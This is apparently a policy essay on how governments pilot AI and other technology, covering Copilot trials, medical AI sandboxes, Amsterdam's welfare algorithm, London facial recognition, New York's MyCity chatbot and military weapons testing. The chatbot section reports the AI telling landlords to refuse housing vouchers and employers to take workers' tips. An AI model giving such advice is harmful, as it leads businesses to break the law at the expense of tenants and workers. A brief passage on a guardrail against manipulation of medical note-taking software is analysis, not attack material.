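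The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) examined the department's own 1,000 licences more closely. For one week, licence holders kept a diary of each task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The department received 300 usable diaries. Unlike the larger survey, the department counted the time spent on a task as time lost if the person did not use what Copilot produced, or did the task only because they had Copilot.

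The department also watched eleven people do short tasks, six with Copilot and five without, and an analyst marked the results without knowing who had used it.

| Task | Time saved per task, from diaries | After the correction | Observed with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising research or reports | 1.6 hours | 0.8 hours | 29 minutes faster, more accurate |
| Writing emails | 0.2 hours | 0.2 hours | 13 seconds faster, slightly more accurate |
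| Data analysis | 2.0 hours | 0.6 hours | 4 minutes slower, less accurate |
| Presentations | 0.8 hours | None | 8 minutes faster, much less accurate |

Data analysis showed one of the largest time savings in the uncorrected diaries, but the Copilot users the department observed were slower at it and made more mistakes. The observed groups were tiny, and the department treats them only as a supplement to the diaries. Still, the presentation results show why time alone is a poor measure, since Copilot users finished sooner but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while those without it scored 5.

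The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity. This does not show that productivity stayed the same, because the department says that productivity was not a key aim and that it collected little data on it. Its evidence came largely from interviews, including six with colleagues who did not have Copilot and had noticed no improvement in those who did. Some users spent the time they saved on strategic work, and others took a lunchtime walk. The department's usage data give a further reason for caution about the 26 minutes. Its licence holders averaged 1.14 Copilot actions per working day, so each action would have had to save about 23 minutes to reach that figure.

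The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) added a comparison group. The department surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 staff without a licence, then adjusted for differences in their jobs, backgrounds and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. This is better evidence than the 26-minute figure, but it still has weaknesses. Staff had volunteered or been nominated for licences, and nobody had measured their work beforehand, so the users may already have been faster workers. All the times were also self-reported.

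The Department for Business and Trade gave about 30% of its licences to randomly chosen staff, to make the sample more representative. It could have run a small randomised trial by also choosing a random group to go without licences and comparing the two groups' finished work. That would have required a good measure of finished work, which is harder to find for policy advice than for benefit claims.

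None of the three evaluations traced the effects of Copilot's mistakes on the people they might affect. At the Department for Business and Trade, 22% of diary keepers said they had seen Copilot present false or misleading information as fact, but that figure excludes errors nobody noticed. The Department for Work and Pensions gave no licences to frontline staff, such as those in jobcentres, so its trial provides little evidence of how Copilot would affect claimants.

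It was also unclear what result would have stopped a wider launch. *Whitehall and AI*, a 2024 commentary by Aiyar-Majeed and Gill for the British think tank Institute for Government, noted that nobody had settled who would evaluate the government's AI pilots or decide which to expand. In April 2025, the Department for Work and Pensions gave all its staff a free version of Copilot with fewer features, nine months before it published its evaluation of the paid version.

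### The AI Airlock

In spring 2024, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) started the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox for medical AI products that current rules fit badly. Developers apply with a product and a regulatory problem, and the agency helps them design tests. The MHRA says selection "does not constitute a regulatory approval", and completing the programme does not bring approval either.

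Four products took part in the pilot. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers seven more, chosen from 51 applications. Four of the seven took part only in workshops, where experts discussed hypothetical situations. The other three also went through tests on controlled data and what the programme calls real-world testing. That term overstates how realistic the tests were, because they used past or synthetic data and kept the products apart from decisions about patients. Like the labour office's background test, they put nobody at risk but can't show how relying on the product changes doctors' decisions.

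The tests nevertheless found a common fault. TORTUS, a product that listens to medical consultations and writes the notes, is meant only to document what was said. In about 39% of real-world notes, the testers detected signs that it had gone further, for instance towards suggesting a diagnosis. With guardrails on, this fell to about 20%. A fault this frequent shows up in a few dozen notes, so the regulator could find it without a trial as large as MASAI. The figures don't measure how many of these notes would have harmed anyone.

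One guardrail, designed to block attempts to manipulate the software, worked well in the virtual tests but had no significant effect in the real-world ones, because real users weren't trying to manipulate it. A second guardrail, which removes invented content, worked in both and may account for much of the fall from 39% to 20%. The MHRA's report concludes that developers may prepare for attacks that rarely happen and miss the variety of ordinary use. That seems right, but removing the first guardrail on this evidence would be a mistake, since attackers may wait until the product is on sale.

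The programme also raised doubts about relying on doctors to catch errors. TORTUS scored 0.989 for precision in real-world testing, and workshop participants expected users to check such a reliable product less carefully over time. Testing lasted about five months, while the programme's technical experts wanted six to twelve months. Even a year might be too short to detect a decline in checking, and tests kept apart from patient care are poorly suited to detecting it.

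The developers wrote the case studies on their own products, and the MHRA then analysed these alongside the workshop discussions. An outside firm, Woodnewton, evaluated the Airlock, but mainly asked whether it was well run and useful to participants. Participants were very satisfied, though their most consistent complaint was that they wanted it to produce clearer regulatory guidance.

The third phase opened on 6 October 2026. It is funded for three years and focuses on monitoring products after they go on sale. On 23 November the agency added a separate Airlock for AI in mental health. As of early December, MHRA's *AI Airlock* page still listed both as open for applications and named no new participants.

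### TEMPO and Medicare

An American pilot goes much further than the Airlock because it lets patients use products that have not been through the usual approval. The FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices, calls it TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes). It covers digital health devices for chronic conditions, whether or not they use AI. The devices reach patients through ACCESS, a ten-year payment model in Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older Americans. ACCESS pays digital health companies according to patients' outcomes instead of the companies' services (Landi, 2026, *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*).

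Under TEMPO, a manufacturer can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements when participants in the ACCESS model use its device for care the model is expected to cover. These requirements include premarket authorisation and the rules for investigational devices. In return, the manufacturer must share data from patients' use of the device, which the FDA will use to judge the device's safety and performance. JD Supra's *FDA Drives Digital Health Forward With Pilot Program for Chronic Condition Devices* adds that manufacturers may also ask for relief from the federal rules on informed consent and ethics boards. If the FDA grants this relief, patients lose protections that people in ordinary medical research have.

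The FDA planned to choose about ten devices in each of four areas, according to Fierce Healthcare's *FDA introduces TEMPO model as companion to CMS ACCESS model*. The areas are early heart, kidney and metabolic disease; established heart, kidney and metabolic disease; muscle and joint problems; and behavioural health. Patients must use the devices outside hospital and with a clinician involved. The FDA said it would screen out devices that could pose a serious risk. But when the law firm ArentFox Schiff examined the plan in *Staying on TEMPO*, the agency had not said what level of risk would exclude a device, or how much evidence a manufacturer needed to be accepted.

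Manufacturers could apply from 2 January 2026, and ACCESS began with its first group in July. That month the FDA named Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, as the first TEMPO participant (Reuter, 2026, *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot*). The agency was still considering other applicants and had set no closing date. It does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026, which is unsurprising so soon after the start.

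How much the FDA can learn from TEMPO will depend on whom it compares the patients with. People often join a programme for high blood pressure after an unusually bad reading, and their next reading tends to be lower whatever they do, so a device that does nothing could seem to work. Paying companies for outcomes also gives them a reason to enrol patients who are likely to improve. A comparison with similar patients who don't have the device, preferably assigned at random, would deal with both problems. Data from users alone would be good for finding frequent malfunctions, but as evidence of benefits it would have much the same weakness as the Copilot survey.

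TEMPO is closer to a government-first rule than MASAI or the Airlock, because a public programme pays for the real-world use of products that lack ordinary approval. However, it doesn't oblige any manufacturer to start there. A government-first rule would also add a public trial before wider sale, whereas TEMPO waives existing requirements so that devices reach patients sooner. This may be a good trade-off for a low-risk device that helps people manage their blood sugar. It would be a much worse one for a device whose failures are rare and severe, because premarket review is a chance to catch such failures before they reach patients.

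Medicare is expanding ACCESS before it has the results. *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the model will also cover chronic lung disease, substance use disorders and quitting tobacco that year. *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that guaranteed payment could increase the use of AI-enabled devices and change how care is delivered. If the data on a TEMPO device are poor, the FDA may have to withdraw it from patients and clinics that already depend on it.

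## Pilots on claimants, patients and passers-by

Patients who use a TEMPO device have agreed to join, but governments have also tried AI systems on people who had little say in whether they took part: welfare applicants in Amsterdam, pedestrians in London, New Yorkers whose landlords and employers asked the city's chatbot for advice, and older Americans who need certain treatments. Of these four pilots, only Amsterdam's ended because of its results.

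### Smart Check in Amsterdam

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether the application looks odd enough to send to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and visit their home. This can delay payments the applicant badly needs, and more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing an algorithm, Smart Check, to take over the caseworkers' first screening. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), officials hoped it would flag fewer people, catch more real errors and save €2.4 million a year.

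The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged any that scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, though other characteristics can stand in for them. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official public entry on the system, describes one employee who checked whether a flagged application really needed investigating, a second who investigated it and a third who made the final decision.

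The city first tried Smart Check, without consequences for anyone, on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* is an analysis by investigative journalists who obtained the code and had the city run tests for them. It reports that the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also checked its own caseworkers, which few governments do, and found roughly the opposite bias, with caseworkers more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

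These comparisons depend on how one defines bias. Lighthouse Reports worked out four measures for the original model:

| Measure | Question it answers | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of all applicants does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | What share of all applicants does it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Of applicants with nothing to investigate, what share does it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
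| False discovery rate | Of flagged applicants, what share had nothing to investigate? | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the last measure. If groups differ in how often their applications really need investigating, a model that makes mistakes generally can't treat them equally on all four measures. Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted each group to bear the same burden of needless investigations.

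To correct the bias, the data scientists gave more weight in training to Western applicants whose applications had needed investigating and to non-Western applicants whose applications had not, and less weight to the reverse cases. On the old applications, this gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

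The city then used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications over several months in 2023, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports, the bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than others. Investigations increased, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. The journalists also found that reweighting had widened a gap that disadvantaged parents, a group the city had not checked for bias.

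The surplus of investigations probably came from a threshold set too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have spotted that mismatch without involving any applicants. The reversal of Smart Check's bias is harder to explain, and it appeared only in real use, not in the trial on old applications.

The size of the fault is less clear. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 10% of them. A rate 22% higher for women would mean about 98 wrongly flagged women and 80 men, and chance would produce a gap that large roughly one time in six. openresearch.amsterdam, a site linked to the city, calls the bias analysis inconclusive, which seems fair. It also reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports deserves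 more trust on that point because it published its figures and code.

The two journalistic accounts disagree about whether there was a comparison group. The Pulitzer Center describes a caseworker reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, Amsterdam gave up its comparison just as mistakes began to affect people.

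The people at risk could object to the pilot but not stop it. In March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and advocates, called for an end to the project. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other characteristics from the scoring and continued the pilot. Elected councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave smaller groups, such as migrant women, no better off.

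Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, had the power to stop the pilot and did so in November 2023, although its manager had wanted another 12 months of testing. The council backed his decision in April 2024, by which time the project had cost an estimated €535,000. Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. By mid-2025 the city had postponed a promised report on that bias several times.

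### Live facial recognition in London

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find. When the software finds a likely match, it alerts officers in a control room, who compare the two pictures and decide whether colleagues on the street should stop the person. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, held ten trials between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*, describe the last six, which they observed from start to finish.

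Those six trials produced 42 alerts that officers could have acted on. Officers dismissed 16 of them on screen and tried to stop 26 people, four of whom disappeared into the crowd. Identity checks on the other 22 showed that the system had matched eight correctly and 14 incorrectly. The force declined to comment on a draft of the report but attacked the findings once they were public, as Thompson (2019) reported in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*.

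The argument was mostly about what to divide by what. The same six trials support very different figures:

| What is counted | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that an identity check confirmed | 8 of 42 | 19% |
| Stops that turned out to be of the wrong person | 14 of 22 | 64% |
| Alerts that officers rejected on screen | 16 of 42 | 38% |
| False alerts among all faces scanned, if the cameras scanned 100,000 | 30 of 100,000 | 0.03% |

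The 81% error rate reported in headlines counts every unconfirmed alert as an error. Nobody checked the identities of the 16 people whose alerts officers dismissed or the four people officers lost, so the share of correct alerts lies between 19% and 67%, probably nearer the bottom. The 38% figure follows a method that evaluators used for trials in South Wales, which assumes that officers judge alerts correctly. That was a poor assumption in London, where officers found 26 alerts credible and were wrong about at least 14.

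Dividing false alerts by the number of faces scanned gives a tiny error rate, because cameras scan thousands of faces an hour and seldom raise an alert. This rate is a reasonable measure of a pedestrian's chance of triggering a false alert, but an officer deciding whether to stop someone needs to know how often alerts are right. Neither figure counts wanted people who walk past undetected. To measure such misses, the force sensibly used a second watchlist of its own staff, since it could tell when they had passed the cameras.

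More broadly, Fussey and Murray complained that the force had planned how to test the software but not its usefulness to the police. Briefings for the Soho trials stressed violent crime, which was concentrated at weekends between 11 p.m. and 4 a.m., but the cameras ran on a Monday and a Tuesday from about 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. There were practical reasons for testing in daylight, but a daytime trial couldn't show whether the cameras helped with violence at night.

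The technology has improved since. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested newer software at the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score from zero to one, and the police choose the score that triggers an alert. Computer Weekly reports that with a threshold of 0.6 and a watchlist of 10,000, the software would falsely match about one passer-by in 6,000, with no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups or between men and women. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, at Cambridge University, welcomed the independent test but cautioned that the result applies at 0.6 or above. The result therefore does not cover a police force that lowers the threshold to catch more people.

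At a threshold of 0.6, false matches are so rare that a test needs a great many faces to compare groups. Real use can supply them. The Metropolitan Police counted ten false alerts among 3.1 million images, according to the AI Incident Database's summary of the force's annual report. Eight involved Black people or members of other ethnic minorities. If half of the people scanned belonged to those groups, chance would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time. This doesn't prove bias, but it is a good reason to keep counting false alerts by ethnic group.

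The force has begun mounting cameras on street furniture such as lampposts, as well as using vans. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed these cameras and officers made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). In June 2026 the force announced that it would put similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. AFP's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) quotes the force's commissioner, Mark Rowley, as arguing that policing will fail if it can't use technology to keep pace with criminals. The arrests are evidence that the cameras find wanted people, but they don't show how many the same officers would have found without them.

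A separate trial by London's rail police did much worse on that score. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the police spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, which led to no arrests. There was only one false match, so the error rate per face was close to zero.

In 2019 Fussey and Murray found no agreed national standards for such trials and no established body to oversee them. They thought a court might well rule the trials unlawful. In 2026 Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, was still asking the police to halt until Parliament legislates.

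### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot as a pilot in October 2023. The city promised business owners "actionable and trusted information", according to Allen's *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*. In March 2024 reporters from the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY questioned the chatbot and found that it told people to break the law. VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC's Troubled Chatbot* reports that it told landlords they could turn away tenants with federal housing vouchers and employers they could take a share of their workers' tips.

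The chatbot's users were business owners, but the people most likely to lose money or a home were their workers and tenants, who had probably never heard of it. This makes the harm hard to measure. If a landlord turns a tenant away, the tenant has no way of knowing that the landlord was following a suggestion from a city website, and a survey of users would miss the tenant.

Mayor Eric Adams kept New York City's chatbot online, arguing that it needed real-world experience to improve, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024). The city changed the page's notice to call the chatbot "a beta product" and told users not to treat its answers as legal advice, even though its purpose was largely to advise on complying with city rules. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called this approach "reckless and irresponsible"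 in NYU's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

Adams's argument would have been stronger if the chatbot's errors had been subtle. Smart Check's bias emerged only when the model was used on new applicants, but reporters found the chatbot's errors by typing in ordinary questions. City lawyers could have done the same before the launch, at little cost, and spared the public the risk.

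In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would close the chatbot to help close a budget gap. He called it "functionally unusable" and cited a cost of around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026) reported that his office had not yet set a date for taking it down. The wider MyCity programme was supposed to let residents apply for all city benefits in one place, but the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that it had achieved little after more than four years and $100 million.

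### WISeR in six American states

Traditional Medicare has mostly paid for treatment without requiring doctors to get permission first. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model introduces prior authorisation for selected treatments in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It began on 1 January 2026 and will run for six years, according to AAMC's *CMMI Releases New Prior Authorization Model for Medicare*. The treatments include skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. Doctors can skip prior authorisation, but then they have no assurance that Medicare will pay.

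Six private companies use AI to assess the requests. Medicare pays them based on how much they reduce unnecessary or uncovered services and lower spending (American College of Physicians, *CMS Introduces Prior Authorization Model That Incorporates Artificial Intelligence in the Process*). A company therefore has a financial reason to recommend refusal in doubtful cases. As a safeguard, Medicare requires a qualified clinician to review every denial. This is worth having, but it depends on clinicians being willing to overrule the software, and London's control rooms showed that human checks can be weak.

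The scheme could still produce good evidence. Medicare holds payment records for every state, so evaluators can compare treatment and spending in the six states with trends elsewhere. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, by the American health policy research group KFF, has figures for 2019 to 2025 on the affected treatments, which could serve as a baseline. But payment records show only that a patient did not have an operation, not whether the patient needed it, and a wrongful refusal saves as much money as a correct one. To tell the two apart, Medicare would need the same check as the labour office (an expert review of a random sample of refusals) and would have to follow the patients afterwards.

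So far the published evidence comes mainly from critics. The Office of Senator Cantwell's *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement* reported longer waits for patients, using data the state hospital association had collected from 16 hospitals in Washington. Hospitals lose income when Medicare refuses treatment, so they are not neutral, and a longer wait doesn't show whether the eventual decision was right. But waiting longer still harms someone in pain, and payment records can easily omit that harm.

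Outsiders have found it hard to learn more. Members of the House of Representatives have written to the head of the agency that runs Medicare to demand data, according to Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*. EFF, a digital rights group, says little is known about the vendors' systems and has sued for records.

In September 2025, before the pilot had any results, the House Appropriations Committee voted to ban spending on it, but the February 2026 budget law did not include the ban. The Affordable Care Act created the Medicare office that runs such pilots. It requires officials to change or end a pilot unless they expect it to save money without worsening care or to improve care without raising spending. It also bars courts from reviewing which pilots officials choose.

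### Consent

The London police put up signs and handed out leaflets to try to get the public's informed consent. On the first morning in Soho, people passed the cameras before they reached the signs. At the other sites, they had a few seconds to read the signs and decide whether to turn round. People could easily avoid the cameras in Romford by crossing the street, but in Stratford they had to take an 18-minute detour or buy a ticket to go through the Underground station.

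People who avoided the cameras could also face police action. Before the Stratford trials, commanders told officers that turning away from the cameras was not in itself grounds for suspicion. By the Romford trials, officers could check the identity of anyone whose avoidance seemed suspicious. They arrested several people who had avoided the cameras, and fined one man £90 after a confrontation that began when he covered his face. The first Romford trial ended early because so many officers were busy with these arrests. Fussey and Murray point out that a medical researcher would treat the same behaviour as a refusal to take part.

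Informing the public also interfered with the police work. Some officers blamed the publicity for the low number of alerts at Stratford, because the whole neighbourhood knew about the cameras by the afternoon. If a trial gives people a real chance to refuse, those on the watchlist will tend to avoid the cameras.

American research rules remove this problem for benefit programmes by not requiring consent. The Common Rule, the main federal regulation on research with human subjects, normally requires informed consent and review by an ethics board. It exempts projects that a federal agency conducts or supports to study or improve a public benefit or service programme, including changes to how people obtain benefits and what the programme pays. The agency must list the project on a public federal website before it starts. WISeR seems to qualify because it changes how patients obtain treatment.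 A city's chatbot with no federal research money usually falls outside the Common Rule, and federal AI policy has its own exemption for some pilots.

A decent argument for the exemption is that a government can change its benefit rules for everybody without asking each claimant, so it would be odd to require consent when it tries the change on a few people first. Requiring consent might also push officials to skip the trial. But a change for everybody usually has to survive public debate, and it affects voters who can punish the politicians responsible. A pilot affects a small group picked by officials, and it may use software that nobody yet knows to be reliable. The exemption also removes the ethics board, not just consent, although an outside reviewer could ask about appeals and stopping rules without giving any claimant a veto.

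The EU AI Act is stricter. Article 60 lets companies test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox, including systems that public authorities use to judge who is entitled to benefits. The tester must submit a plan to the national market surveillance authority for approval. In most countries, the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days. A test may last up to six months and can be extended once, by up to six more. Qualified people must oversee it, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. The tester remains liable for damage.

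Before asking for participants' consent under Article 61, the tester must explain the test's purpose and length, any inconvenience, the right to refuse or leave, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. The tester must then date and document the consent and give each participant a copy. Amsterdam's pilot took place before the Act, but a similar test today would need consent from each applicant, and refusals would make its results less representative.

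These articles protect people only while a system is being tested. Once the provider has completed the Act's assessment and put the system into ordinary service, an office can use it on claimants without their consent. A city that believes its software is ready therefore has an incentive to finish the paperwork and launch rather than run a careful test that every applicant can refuse.

The Act makes an exception for police, who can test a system without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. Neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people involved, and the police must delete those people's personal data afterwards. The Act doesn't apply in Britain, but London's trials would have broken the rule on negative effects because they led to wrongful stops. Police in Berlin had instead used a watchlist of volunteers, which lets officers judge alerts on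 screen and lets testers check those judgements without anyone stopping a stranger. Such a trial could have taught Fussey and Murray most of what they learned about false alerts and officers' poor judgement, but not how officers treat people who avoid the cameras.

### Who takes the risk and who benefits

The main moral objection to captive trials is that they use people with few choices to make a product safer for people with more. If the labour office in the earlier example finds that its software mishandles seasonal workers' claims, the vendor can correct the fault before selling to insurers. The insurers' customers get a better product, but the seasonal workers have already gone weeks without money. They were poorly placed to bear the loss, since people claim unemployment benefit when they have no wages.

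Pilots are usually defended on the grounds that they harm fewer people than a full launch. If software wrongly refuses 1% of eligible claimants, a trial on 5,000 of them harms 50 people, whereas a launch to a million harms 10,000, so an office that stops after the trial spares 9,950 people. In the Netherlands, a national system for detecting fraud in childcare benefits led to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents over six years, pushed some into poverty and brought down the government in 2021. By contrast, Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot processed fewer than 1,600 applications before the city abandoned it.

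This reply is partly convincing for Amsterdam. The city had built Smart Check for its own use, so the trial spared later welfare applicants in the same city, many of whom may have been in the trial themselves. Under a government-first rule, many of those spared would be private companies' customers who had never faced the trial's risks. The trial is still justified on the numbers, but who should pay for it is a separate question. If insurers and their customers benefit from errors made in a labour office, the vendor could at least pay to correct them quickly and compensate the people affected, and add the cost to its price.

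The arithmetic also holds only if somebody stops the pilot when the results are bad. If a bad pilot is expanded instead, its first users have taken the risk for no benefit. Groot Wassink stopped his pilot after a few months. New York kept its chatbot for nearly two years after reporters exposed its failings, and Australia turned its Robodebt pilot into a national scheme that raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients.

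Pilots on the public should sometimes be compared with safer trials, not only with a general launch. New York could have tested its chatbot on its own lawyers, and London could have used volunteers. Those trials would have found most of the same faults while harming hardly anyone, so protecting people from later harm doesn't justify how the two pilots treated the public. Amsterdam had a much better case for needing real applicants, because it had already run a harmless test and corrected the fault it found. Even so, it could have kept caseworkers screening every application alongside the model and sent people to investigators only when the caseworkers agreed.

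## What military operational testing has caught and missed

Soldiers have even less say than benefit claimants over the systems the government tries out on them, and a weapon that fails can get them killed. Since the 1980s, American law has required ordinary troops to test major weapons in realistic conditions before full production starts. These tests regularly find serious faults, but much less often stop the Pentagon from buying the faulty systems.

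### From prototype to full production

Engineers first check a new weapon against its technical specifications in developmental tests. The Pentagon then orders a small batch, known as low-rate initial production, and ordinary troops try the weapon in an operational test. Section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code defines this as a field test under realistic combat conditions to find out whether the weapon is effective and suitable for "typical military users". Roughly, a weapon is effective if a unit equipped with it can carry out its mission, and suitable if the unit can keep it working with the training and maintenance it will actually get. A new radio might reach its specified range in a developmental test and still be unsuitable because soldiers in gloves can't work the buttons.

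The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a civilian whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, oversees the operational tests of major programmes. Under section 4171 of the U.S. Code, nobody may start such a test until the Director has approved the plan and its funding in writing. The Director also decides how many weapons the test needs. The contractor's employees can't take part unless they would also help to operate or maintain the system in combat, and computer simulation alone doesn't satisfy the requirement. The Director's office, DOT&E, also approves the threats and targets used in the test, so a military service can't choose easy ones on its own.

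After the test, the Director writes a report on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable. The Director sends the same report to the defence secretary and the defence committees of Congress. The secretary may attach comments but can't edit it. The Pentagon can't make a final decision to go beyond low-rate production until the committees have the report.

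The Director can therefore delay full production but can't forbid it, because the law requires a report but doesn't require it to be favourable. The Pentagon can also put a system into use before the report is ready, and the Director then only has to submit the report as soon as practicable. The Director's only real veto is over test plans. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office approved 87 test plans in the year to September 2025 and rejected one test plan and one broader test strategy. Neither of the rejected documents included the resources needed to check that its simulations were accurate.

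The law protects the Director's independence fairly well. The Director can go straight to the defence secretary without anyone's approval and doesn't answer to the officials who buy weapons. But the president can dismiss the Director, as long as he tells Congress why. Funding for each test also comes from the budget of the programme being tested, so a manager who has overspent has a reason to want a small test. That is presumably why the Director must approve the funding as well as the plan.

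### The Sergeant York and the Bradley

The army wanted the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis, to protect its armoured units from helicopters and planes. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Warren's office (2026) lists the gun's test failures and the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam among the scandals that led Congress to create the Director's post in 1983, after a Senate vote of 91 to 5. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York in 1985 after further operational tests. The army had spent about $1.8 billion on it.

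This is the best-known case of operational testing stopping a weapon. The army had already started production, so the tests saved only the cost of the remaining guns. The decision to stop was Weinberger's, and a secretary who wanted the gun badly enough could have read the same results and asked for improvements.

The dispute over the Bradley, an armoured vehicle that carries infantry, was about how to test it. James Burton, an air force colonel working at the Pentagon, wanted to fire real anti-tank weapons at Bradleys loaded with fuel and ammunition, because burning fuel and exploding ammunition could kill a crew that survived the first hit. Army officials resisted and preferred more limited tests. According to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), they allegedly misled lawmakers about how the vehicle performed. In 1986 Congress made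 DOT&E responsible for overseeing live-fire testing. Later Bradleys had more armour and a lining to catch fragments.

An army that fires at an empty vehicle can truthfully report a live-fire test. Similarly, an AI vendor could test its benefits software only on well-documented claims from people with one employer, and it would get an excellent score without being tested on the claims most likely to go wrong. The American rule that an independent official must approve the test plan beforehand is a good answer to this problem. It would also have helped in London, where the police planned how to test their facial recognition software but not how to test whether it was useful to them.

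### The F-35

The American air force, navy and marines and allied countries all fly the F-35 fighter jet. Its main operational test ended only in September 2023. DOT&E reported on it in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production that March. The same year, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that more than 990 jets had already been delivered. Some had gone to allied governments, which hadn't waited for the test either.

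The Pentagon could legally buy F-35s before operational testing was complete because it still classed the production as low-rate. Defense One (2022) quoted GAO's finding that the programme was buying up to 152 aircraft a year while problems with its flight simulators delayed the end of testing. GAO warned that the more jets the Pentagon bought before testing ended, the more it might have to spend repairing them if the tests found faults. GAO also calculated that a third of all planned F-35s could be in service before testing was complete (Defense News, *One-third of F-35s could be delivered before operational testing is complete*).

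The repair bill is hard to separate from the F-35's other costs. GAO found in 2024 that the programme was more than a decade late and $209 billion over its original budget, but that overrun covers the growth of the whole programme, not just repairs to jets bought too early. Buying early also replaced ageing aircraft sooner and kept the factories working. The Pentagon may have been right to accept some repairs in exchange, but it gave up most of its ability to act on a bad test result, since scrapping 990 jets was unrealistic when even cancelling the Sergeant York had been painful.

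The same pattern has continued with the F-35's upgrades. A new set of onboard computers performed so badly in developmental tests that the programme put finished jets into storage. The services then agreed to accept the jets with software that lacked some combat functions already working on older F-35s. By September 2025, the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had delivered 158 jets with the new computers. According to DOT&E, none of those delivered to the American services was fit for combat. GAO reported in 2025 that the wider modernisation programme was more than $6 billion over its original estimate and at least five years late.

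### How often systems pass

DOT&E's annual report gives totals for all the systems the office reached a verdict on. Survivability is the ability to withstand attack, including cyberattack.

| Verdict | Fiscal years 2016–2024 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 89 of 167 (53%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| Suitable | 77 of 159 (48%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |
| Survivable | 40 of 132 (30%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

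About half of the systems therefore failed to get a clean verdict on effectiveness, and slightly more than half failed to get one on suitability. That is good evidence that operational testing is useful, because engineers normally test a system before troops do. But the figures don't prove that the troops discovered all these faults, because some managers probably knew from developmental tests that their system was unreliable and went ahead anyway. The systems without a clean verdict also include some that DOT&E judged partly effective or partly suitable. In 2025, it judged four systems partly effective and two partly suitable.

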